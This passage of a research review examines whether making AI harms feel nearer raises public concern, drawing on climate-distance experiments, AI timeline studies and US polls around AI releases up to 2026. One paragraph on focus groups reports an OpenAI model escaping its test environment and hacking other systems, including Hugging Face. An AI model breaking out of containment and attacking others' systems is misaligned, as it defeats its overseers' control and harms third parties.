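Menon and Zhang's study is one of the few that randomly assigned people to read that an AI danger was near or far. Researchers on climate change have run many more experiments of this kind, because campaigners and psychologists long suspected that people do little about climate change when it seems to be a problem for other places and later years. The second step of the nearness claim rests on the same assumption about AI, that remoteness lowers concern.

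### Climate change as the best-studied case

People who feel closer to climate change worry about it more. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon's *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012) reports interviews with 1,822 people in Great Britain in early 2010. Respondents were more concerned if they expected climate change to affect their own area and people like them, if they expected its effects sooner, and if they were surer that it was real. Together, the distance measures accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern, which is a lot for a survey.

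Part of that figure comes from overlap between the questions. The measure of uncertainty, which stood for distance in likelihood, included whether people thought the seriousness of climate change was exaggerated, and anyone who thinks so has more or less said they aren't very concerned. The measure of concern also included worry about personal effects, so people who expected climate change to affect people like themselves would score higher on it.

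One kind of distance, the belief that climate change would mostly affect developing countries, did not fit the pattern. People who held this belief were no less concerned than others once Spence and colleagues controlled for the other measures, and they were more prepared to cut their energy use. Perhaps they felt responsible for harm to poorer people.

Respondents also did not generally see climate change as remote. Forty-one percent said Britain was already feeling the effects, and 49% rejected the idea that it would mostly affect places far away, while 32% accepted it. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. The review drew on 27 polls from around the world, according to *Most people already think climate change is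 'here and now'* (2023), a UNSW article by the psychologist Ben Newell. In 1997, almost half of American respondents already believed climate change was under way. But these polls don't show how near the worst effects seem to people, who can believe that summers have become hotter and still think of flooded cities as a problem for 2100.

Experiments avoid the overlap between questions because participants all answer the same questions after seeing different material. In *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) knew of three experiments that varied only how distant the described effects were. One compared regional with national climate trends. Another showed participants flooding caused by sea-level rise, either in the British city where the study took place or in continental Europe. The nearer version did not increase support for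 action in either of these two experiments.

The third experiment looked more encouraging. People who saw a poster about a local effect, such as forest fires or a beetle infestation, were more willing to act than people who saw no poster, while a poster about rising seas worldwide made no statistically significant difference. However, the researchers never compared the two posters with each other, so the results don't show that the local one worked better. One poster can reach statistical significance and the other narrowly miss it even when their effects are almost the same.

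Later experiments have mostly been disappointing too. Van Valkengoed's team examined 30 studies and found that reducing psychological distance does not reliably increase climate action. Newell had urged caution about the idea in a 2015 review with Rachel McDonald. In an example he gives, people who watched videos about the effects of climate change had the same intentions whether the videos showed local or faraway places.

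Brügger and colleagues offer some reasons why a nearer description might fail or backfire. If construal-level theory is right, such a description may draw attention to practical sacrifices, such as giving up a car, and away from values. People also care about different places, so a description of flooding in Leeds may move someone with deep roots there but not a newcomer with family on three continents. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* gives some support to the idea that distance changes what people rely on. In two experiments it reports, people who focused on distant climate change relied more on their scepticism when deciding what to support, while people who focused on near climate change relied more on fear. If so, the same description could raise support among the fearful but do little for everyone else, and average support would barely change.

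Studies of real floods and other extreme weather have had equally mixed results. One found that Britons who had recently been through a flood worried more about climate change and were more willing to save energy, but others found no such effect. The effect is more consistent among people who blame climate change for what happened to them. Likewise, an accident involving an AI system may do little to raise concern about AI if the victims blame bad management.

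The best evidence on the other side comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The intervention designed to make climate change feel closer did most to strengthen people's belief that it is a threat. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites this as a reason to keep trying to reduce distance. But the gain was only about 2%, which an experiment with a few hundred participants would usually miss, so the 30 smaller studies do not really conflict with the large one. Making climate change seem nearer probably makes people slightly more convinced of the danger, but nobody has shown that it reliably changes what they do.

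### Three dates for transformative AI

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults about "transformative AI" that would put people out of work. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no forecast. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about job loss, and said whether they supported various policies.

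Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's paper, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three groups that read a forecast were, when combined, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same.

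UC Merced's news story reported that anxiety rose slightly with earlier dates. But it also reported that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, which suggests the opposite. The abstract is a better guide because it gives the researchers' own conclusions.

The 2060 result does not show that a distant date frightens people more than a near one. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 610 members. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, and whether a smaller effect reaches significance depends partly on luck. Combining the three forecast groups lowers the detectable difference to about 0.13, which may be why the combined effect was clear when most of the separate ones were not.

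If people discount future harms, they should have given the 2026 forecast much more weight than the 2060 one. In March 2024, those dates were roughly 2 and 36 years away. The hyperbolic formula with a *k* of 0.25 gives the harm a weight of 0.67 at 2 years and 0.10 at 36, a ratio of almost seven. The exponential formula with a rate of 5% gives a ratio of 5.5. Even someone who discounts by 1% a year should have given the earlier harm about 40% more weight.

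Worry about job loss rose in the group that read about 2060, although many of today's workers will have retired by then. The date should therefore matter to people thinking about their own jobs, even if they don't discount future risks. Many of these readers must have paid little attention to the year, and either responded to the general message that AI could do work like theirs or thought of their children.

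### Why the date made so little difference

Participants may not have believed the early dates. Menon and Zhang suggest that a forecast for 2060 may have seemed more credible than one for 2026. Disbelief would not have to be extreme to cancel the effect of discounting. Suppose a reader's worry depends on the weight of the harm multiplied by how likely she thinks the forecast is. If the weights are 0.67 for the early forecast and 0.10 for the late one, the two worry her equally when she finds the early one 15% as likely as the late one, for example 9% against 60%. Many people who read in spring 2024 that machines might replace nurses within two years could have doubted the early forecast that much.

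Reading about shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to happen, according to UC Merced. The experiment is good evidence that a short text with an early date does not make the public more worried. Because it hardly changed how near people thought the harm was, it is much weaker evidence about people who have come to believe that the date is early.

A single short text may also have been too weak to have much effect, whatever the date, but timing has made a difference in experiments with equally short texts. In Coleman and DeSteno's experiment, people who read about Mary's broken ankle felt 0.23 standard deviations less distress if it happened 25 years later. With 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang would have detected a difference of that size about 98% of the time. People reading about Mary had no reason to doubt the date, because it was part of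 a story, whereas people who read a forecast can reject it.

Another possible explanation is that participants had already seen similar predictions. ChatGPT had been available for 16 months by then, and newspapers had printed many predictions about AI and jobs, so even people in the control group had presumably seen some. Prior exposure cannot explain all the results, because reading any forecast still raised concern about unemployment. But it could explain why the dates had no additional effect, if people had already decided when they expected AI to arrive.

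The explanation that most weakens the nearness claim is that people care whether AI will take jobs but hardly care when. Law and colleagues found something similar when they studied lives saved, as it made little difference whether the people lived 100 or 100,000 years from now. To distinguish this explanation from disbelief, researchers could ask people to suppose that AI will replace most workers by a certain year and say how worried they would be. If people were equally worried about 2026 and 2060, timing would not matter much. If they were more worried about 2026, disbelief would be the likelier explanation for Menon and Zhang's result.

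### When people write themselves into the story

Newer experiments have made a risk feel much closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. A participant fills in a form about her circumstances, and the system uses her answers to write an opening, work out how the event would affect her and plan a plot. She then continues the story for several minutes. Whenever she pauses, the system suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

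The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. Those who used the system for its main purpose wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, one comparison group read a story by an expert and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the personal stories increased participants' sense that the issue was close to their own lives and their support for policies to address it.

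| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The treatment made science funding feel far more personal, so a weak treatment does not explain why support for it hardly rose. If the whole effect on support came from closeness, each standard deviation of closeness would have raised support by about 0.13 for science funding (0.10 ÷ 0.80) and 0.74 for satellite security (0.67 ÷ 0.90). Closeness alone can hardly explain a difference that large.

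What people already knew probably explains some of it. In the science experiment, support rose by 0.32 standard deviations among people who said they were unfamiliar with the issue, compared with those who read the expert's story, and barely changed among others. A commuter who has never thought about satellites learns from the exercise that her phone, bank and train may depend on them, and she might have responded just as much to the same information in a dull leaflet. The two experiments also measured support differently, with two questions on science funding and seven on satellites.

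Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated statistically how much of the change in support was due to a change in closeness. For science funding, compared with unrelated writing, their estimate was 0.33, more than three times the total change of 0.10. Taken literally, this would mean that the rest of the exercise reduced support by 0.23. More likely, people who already favour science funding also tend to feel that it matters to their own lives, so the two are correlated even where neither causes the other. The researchers note that they did not randomize closeness, so the estimate cannot show cause and effect.

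AI has features of both cases. Most people have heard a lot about AI and jobs, so a personal story about losing a job might change few minds. Far fewer have considered what would happen if an AI system running a port or a power grid stopped obeying its operators, so they might learn something from a story about it.

### Present harms compared with extinction

Other experiments have compared different harms instead of varying the date of one harm. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. They showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, some described its present effects on society, and others described its benefits.

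The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people remained concerned about present problems. Participants in the United States and Britain worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

The gap in concern may not be due to nearness, because Hoes and Gilardi randomized the headlines, whereas everyone rated both kinds of harm. The harms also differ in how likely they seem. AI systems have already treated real people unfairly, but some respondents probably think extinction by AI is impossible, and they might worry less about it even if it were predicted for next year. The "immediate" harms also include job losses, which were still a prediction for most people.

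*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared harms that differ even more. The researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might mobilize the public. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to recommend a campaign strategy. Organizations that plan to campaign on everyday harms have an interest in finding that such messages work. But they also say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they were not looking for a reason to dismiss that danger. Their test measured how well messages might mobilize people, and a message can badly frighten someone without making them want to join a campaign.

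The paper gives three reasons why existential risk did poorly. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The first reason is hard to reconcile with other evidence in the paper. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, then rose when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were also about death, but they had a victim whom parents could picture as their own child and a company to hold responsible.

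A message about children has several advantages over one about extinction besides nearness. Parents feel protective, can picture a remedy, and have heard of real cases. Menon and Zhang's experiment offers a partial check for jobs, because it kept the harm the same and changed only the date. The date made no clear difference, so people expecting job losses sooner may explain little of why messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in the message tests. To find out, Trippenbach and colleagues would need to give each harm an early date in some messages and a late one in others.

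They discuss one awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 film that they say made the public take nuclear war more seriously. Nuclear war was an existential threat that had never happened on that scale, but they answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This argument relies on availability and does not require viewers to have thought that a war was close.

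A message about AI's effects can shift opinion even when it gives no date. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Those who read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions were 6.7 percentage points more likely than a control group to want politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement lowered support for intervention by 2.6 points.

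Getting people to act was harder. Participants could choose a petition and follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but about 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign than reading nothing.

### Using AI and watching it work

All these experiments used words. The nearness claim also covers demonstrations, and for most people the most direct one is using an AI system themselves. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested how this affects people's sense of risk. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three office-style tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not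 to.

The researchers had predicted that the users would be more afraid of losing their jobs and more hostile to AI. But users did not think they were at greater risk of losing their job to technology, or to a person who was better at using it. They became more positive about AI and were more likely to say it benefited them and society. They were also less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use.

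However, using ChatGPT did make people more favourable to progressive social policies. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI but thought others would lose, and so wanted the government to help those people. The researchers had not preregistered this explanation, so it needs a separate test. It resembles a finding from the British climate survey, in which people who expected others to suffer most were more willing to act.

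The experiment is also relevant to YouGov's finding that frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them. If using AI causes worry, the group that used ChatGPT should have become more worried, but it became less worried. That makes age a likelier explanation of YouGov's figures. Half an hour with a chatbot is not the same as years of use, though, and everyone in the British sample already had a ChatGPT account, so for many of them the tasks were probably not a first encounter. The ChatGPT of 2023 also needed a person to give it each task and check the result, whereas current systems can do a day's programming with little help.

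First-hand use can thus make a technology feel nearer while its harms feel no nearer, or even further away. This counts against the third step of the nearness claim, at least for demonstrations in which people use AI as a tool. For example, someone who writes a better email with ChatGPT learns that it is useful to her.

Watching AI do one's job may have a different effect. In a 2025 experiment described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and co-workers showed people videos of language models performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A translator who watches a model translate a contract sees the work done without her, whereas participants in the British study kept control of the task and presumably took credit for the result.

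Recent focus groups suggest that an AI system's misbehaviour can be more persuasive than its skill. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested a script about AI risk on groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. It mostly convinced the liberals, but not the conservatives, that catastrophe was worth worrying about. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

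This was not a randomized experiment. Different groups heard the two scripts weeks apart, and the August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They had known these stories for years without treating them as evidence, and a real incident may have given them a reason to do so. The account of the hack did not predict when a catastrophe might happen, so if it changed their minds, it probably made one seem more likely.

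## Polls before and after major AI releases

A major AI release reaches millions of people over several months, through news, conversation and first-hand use, whereas a chatbot exercise or a short text reaches a few hundred people for a few minutes. If the fourth step of the nearness claim is right, polls taken after a release should show more concern than polls taken before it. Pollsters have asked Americans some of the same questions since 2021, so this can be checked.

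### What a fair comparison needs

Polls taken before and after a release need the same wording, because a small difference in wording can change the result more than any event does. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reported that 51% of American men and 40% of women were more excited than concerned about AI in mid-July 2023. The Harris Poll ran that survey for MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Two weeks later, Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) put the overall share at 10%. The results differ because Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, which 36% did, while MITRE's figures leave hardly anyone in the middle. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that many people choose a middle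 answer when a survey offers one.

The samples must be comparable too. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, and he gives an example of why. In one such poll, a fifth of adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew asked people it had recruited at random. A pollster who switched between the two kinds of sample could report a large shift in opinion that never happened.

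The interview dates also matter, because they can be long before publication. McClain and Park (2026) published *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* on August 18, but Pew had finished the interviews by June 28. A reader going by the publication date would place the poll after the AI security incidents of July, which no respondent could have heard about.

Ideally, little else happens between the two polls. A change between polls taken a week before and a week after a release has fewer rival explanations than a change between polls taken eight months apart.

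Chance can also produce a difference. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,100 people before a release and another 1,100 after it, and exactly half the public is worried throughout. The two results will still differ slightly because each poll reaches different people. In 95% of such pairs, the difference will be smaller than:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,100) ≈ 0.042

The threshold for telling a real change between two polls from noise is about 4 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be noise. For an answer that only a fifth of people give, the threshold is about 3 points. Pollsters also weight their results, counting some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the results less precise and raises the threshold. In the survey described in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), weighting widened the margin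 of error by a factor of about 1.3, which would raise a threshold of 4.2 points to 5.4. Polls of this size can therefore miss a real change of 3 or 4 points as easily as they can show a change that didn't happen.

### ChatGPT and the rise of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Pew has the longest series of polls spanning that date. It has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the results from Pew Research Center (2026).

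| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points between the second and third waves, far more than chance could explain. It has since stayed within two points of its 2023 level.

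The 2021 figure is a little less comparable than the others because Pew worded the question differently that year. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. From 2022 it dropped the explanation and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". A program that recognises speech sounds fairly harmless, so the older wording may have drawn calmer answers. If so, concern fell slightly between 2021 and 2022, but the figures don't show it because the wording changed.

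MITRE (2023) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI controlling infrastructure such as water and electricity fell from 77% to 63% between October 2021 and November 2022. Concern about self-driving vehicles fell from 76% to 64%, and concern about malicious uses of AI fell from 82% to 78%. The rise in concern in 2023 was therefore probably not the continuation of an earlier trend.

Pew's December 2022 wave is an imperfect baseline because ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks. Few Americans had probably used it by then, but it had been in the news. Concern was only one percentage point higher than a year earlier, so the release evidently caused no immediate jump. Whatever raised concern did so over the following seven and a half months.

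The MITRE-Harris series includes a wave from before the release. In early November 2022, 48% of adults agreed that AI was safe and secure, and by July 2023 only 39% did. The share who thought industry should invest more in making AI trustworthy rose from 70% to 81%. With about 2,050 respondents in each wave, the noise threshold is about 3 points before weighting, so both changes are probably real. The release may not be the only cause, because a lot else happened in those eight months.

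| Date | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| November 3–7, 2022 | MITRE-Harris poll: 48% consider AI safe and secure |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 12–18, 2022 | Pew poll: 38% more concerned than excited |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model |
| March 22, 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful |
| May 30, 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
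| July 13–17, 2023 | MITRE-Harris poll: 39% consider AI safe and secure |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | Pew poll: 52% more concerned than excited |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 demonstrated AI's capabilities, whereas the letter and the statement warned of its risks. The warnings could have frightened people who had never used a chatbot, and neither poll series can separate their effect from that of the releases. The two influences were also connected. The letter named GPT-4 as the point beyond which companies should stop, and newspapers might have ignored it if their readers had not just seen what chatbots could do. Even if the warnings had most of the effect on opinion, the releases may have made people listen to them.

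YouGov polls narrow the timing a little. The share of employed Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry rose from 29% in March 2023 to 41% in July. Much of that change in opinion therefore came at least three months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that people responded to GPT-4, the warnings or their own growing experience rather than to the first announcement.

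In Pew's surveys, concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little, so greater awareness alone does not explain the overall increase. The share who had heard a lot grew by 7 points between the two waves, to 33%. But in December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less often concerned (31%) than people who had heard a little (39%). If opinions within each group had stayed the same, moving 7% of the public from "a little" to "a lot" would have lowered overall concern by about half a point.

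These polls measured feelings and trust, but not when people expected powerful AI. The Sentience Institute included timing among the 86 questions it asked 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a separate sample of 1,169 between April and June 2023. *Concern over AI increasing since emergence of ChatGPT* (Williams, 2023) reports that people in 2023 saw AI as more of a threat, expected sentient AI (AI with feelings or experiences of its own) sooner, and were more in favour of banning technologies related to it.

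Perceived nearness and perceived threat rose together, as the nearness claim predicts. However, both national averages could have risen without the same individuals changing on both. People also became more likely to see AI as having a mind and more concerned about its welfare, so they did not simply become more afraid. ChatGPT is one possible cause of the change in views on sentience. Another is the 2022 news coverage of Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, who suggested that one of the company's AI systems might be sentient.

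### Three flat years

Between 2023 and 2026, AI improved enormously. If each advance made harms seem nearer, and nearness raised concern, Pew's figure should have kept rising.

Pew's question could fail to detect some growth in concern. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now seriously alarmed would give the same answer both times. A release that both impresses and worries people may not change the balance between excitement and concern. The question also refers to the use of AI in daily life, which may make people think of chatbots and customer service rather than catastrophe.

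The availability account fits the pattern better than discounting does. ChatGPT gave many people their first real example of a machine that could write and converse, and later models were better examples of something already familiar. People who discount future harms should have grown steadily more concerned as the expected dates of those harms came closer, unless they did not notice this or did not believe it.

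The flat average also hides a rise in concern in some age groups and a fall in others. This table, from McClain and Park, shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

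Concern rose in every age group in 2023. After that, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. If the same releases made AI's harms seem nearer to everyone and also produced this split, different harms must have seemed near to each group.

Jobs are one possible explanation, since young people are starting their careers. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But the share among those aged 50 to 64 also rose, from 69% to 72%, while their concern about AI fell. Perhaps many of them expect to retire before the jobs disappear.

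Answers to other polls changed while answers to Pew's did not. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of the increase probably came from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. But the share expecting more good also fell, from 38% to 34%. Pew measured whether people felt more concerned than excited, and that feeling can change at a different time from a judgment about harm. Trust in companies improved during part of the period when Pew's results were flat. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024.

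### Two releases in 2026

Two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center allow a closer comparison for the spring and early summer of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone. The Center interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 people taking part both times.

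Re-interviewing the same people removes much of the noise, because a change in the result can't come from reaching a different mix of optimists and pessimists. The table gives the results for everyone in each wave, then the change among those who took part in both, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Opinion | Feb.–March | June–July | Change among the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
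| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Expectations of national harm did not rise. The interval makes an increase of more than about two points unlikely, so the two releases probably worried very few people, if any. Individuals did change their answers (the correlation between a person's first and second answers was only 0.64), but about as many became more hopeful as more worried.

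The nearness claim may have failed here because it requires people to be aware of a demonstration, and many may not have noticed the releases. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first wave and 76% in the second, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The public could not try Mythos Preview at all. Its main strength was in computer security, and ordinary readers may find it hard to judge how a model that can break into software affects them. Fable 5 had been available for only a week when the second wave began.

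The change looks larger among people who did not use AI. The share of them expecting a negative national impact rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. These shifts are weak evidence that the releases polarised the public, because Annenberg regrouped people in each wave by how often they had used AI in the past month. Someone who stopped using chatbots in May could therefore change the results for both groups without changing her opinion. There were also only 195 non-users in the first wave and 253 in the second, so the 8-point rise could be noise.

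The Quinnipiac University Poll also reported little change, over a longer period. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March, before both releases and the summer's incidents, and 53% in September, after them. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that concern had risen quickly by September. The trend pollsters find may therefore depend on whether they ask about everyday life or about AI's risks in general.

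### Nearness, or a dispute about land and power

Opposition to local data centres rose sharply in Annenberg's panel, the only result to change that much. This seems to support the nearness claim, because people grew more hostile to the part of AI that could be built near them while their view of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. But in a survey report by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), Seb Wride, head of research at the polling firm Public First, says the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general" and puts developers on the front line of an otherwise intangible argument.

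General concern about AI did not grow in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel over the months when opposition to local data centres rose 12 points, so it can hardly have caused that rise. Opinions about AI also varied with how much people used it, while opinions about data centres barely did. According to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54% of people who never used AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, but 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre.

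People who protest against data centres often give reasons that would apply to any large factory that uses a lot of water. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that Sharmin Hossain cited climate change, water use and the rising cost of electricity at a rally in Philadelphia in August. She also objected to surveillance, which concerns how the computers are used. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that more Americans had come to see data centres as a drain on resources since January. It also describes the opposition as uniquely American at the moment. Fear of AI alone would not explain this, because people in other countries can read about the same AI models, but American electricity bills, planning disputes and political campaigns might.

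The wording of Annenberg's question gives another reason to doubt that nearness explains the change. It asked about data centres "in your area" both times, so the imagined building was equally close in February and June. If nearness does explain the change, the building must have come to seem closer in some other way, probably because people thought it more likely to be built. That is quite possible, since protests had spread to dozens of states by August, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large centres. Someone who thought their town an unlikely site in February might have read about a proposal in the next county by June.

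Or her opinion of AI may have stayed the same, and she may have found something local to oppose. Someone who already expected AI to do harm could do little about Anthropic's next model, but she could speak at a planning meeting once neighbours told her a data centre was coming. In that case, nearness would have affected what people were willing to oppose without making them more worried.

Researchers could test these explanations against each other. If the nearness of AI matters, opposition should have risen most among people who live near a proposed site, and an AI data centre should be less popular than a factory that uses as much land, water and power. If resources are the problem, people should object to the two about equally. ITIF's survey found that data centres were Americans' least favoured form of development, but few other kinds of building use as much electricity, so the result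 fits both explanations.

For now, a separate dispute over energy and land seems the better explanation for most of the rise in opposition, though AI's poor reputation may be making that dispute harder to resolve. Opposition rose 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so partisan loyalty is unlikely to be the main cause.

Some accounts make the shift look larger than it was. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* reports that willingness to support a local data centre fell from a little under half to about 20% in six months, but the earlier figure came from other national polls. Annenberg, which asked the same question each time, found a smaller drop, from 21% in February and March to 14% later.

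### Worry about one's own job

Among repeated poll measures, worry about one's own job should respond most directly if people react to AI that can do work like theirs. Quinnipiac University asked employed Americans how concerned they were that AI might make their job obsolete. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports a similar Gallup series, in which the share of workers with this worry rose 7 points in a year. Annenberg asked about losing a job or hours in its spring wave, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) released the results for employed people.

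| Series | What workers were worried about | Share worried |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI making their job obsolete | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | Technology making their job obsolete | 20% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| YouGov | AI costing them their job, hours or pay | 34% (August 2024), 36% (spring 2026) |
| Annenberg | AI costing them their job or hours | 41% (February–March 2026) |
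| MITRE-Harris | AI replacing their job | 52% (July 2023) |

Figures in different rows cannot be reliably compared. Comparing MITRE's 2023 figure with Quinnipiac's 2026 figure would suggest that worry fell by almost half, but worry rose in Quinnipiac's own series. Questions about lost hours and pay are also broader than questions about losing a job altogether.

Personal worry did not rise steadily as AI models improved. In Quinnipiac's series, it fell 3 points between 2023 and 2025, although models improved greatly in that time. That fall may be noise. The 9-point rise over the following year is probably real, because the March 2026 poll included roughly 900 employed people, and with two samples of that size, a difference of more than about 5 points after weighting is unlikely to be sampling noise. YouGov's figures barely changed.

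Quinnipiac finished its interviews on March 23, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so neither of the spring's releases can explain the increase in worry it found. The year Gallup measured ended later and included both releases, but worry did not rise by more. Although the surveys differ in their questions and samples, together they suggest that much of the change happened before those models appeared.

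Workers may respond to what employers do with AI rather than to what AI can do. A model that can draft contracts poses little threat to a paralegal until her firm buys it, which might be a year or two later. This delay could explain why worry stayed flat and then rose. Still, only about 3% of employed adults in a YouGov survey said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Roughly 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited it with a promotion or other advancement. Most of the worry must therefore come from news, colleagues and guesswork.

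The state of the job market also matters. In YouGov's August 2024 survey, 58% of workers who thought the job market was bad expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 32% of those who thought it was good. A wave of ordinary layoffs could therefore make AI look more threatening even without a new model. The share of all workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry rose from 41% in July 2023 to 48% in August 2024, then returned to 41% in YouGov's spring 2026 survey, although AI capability had not fallen.

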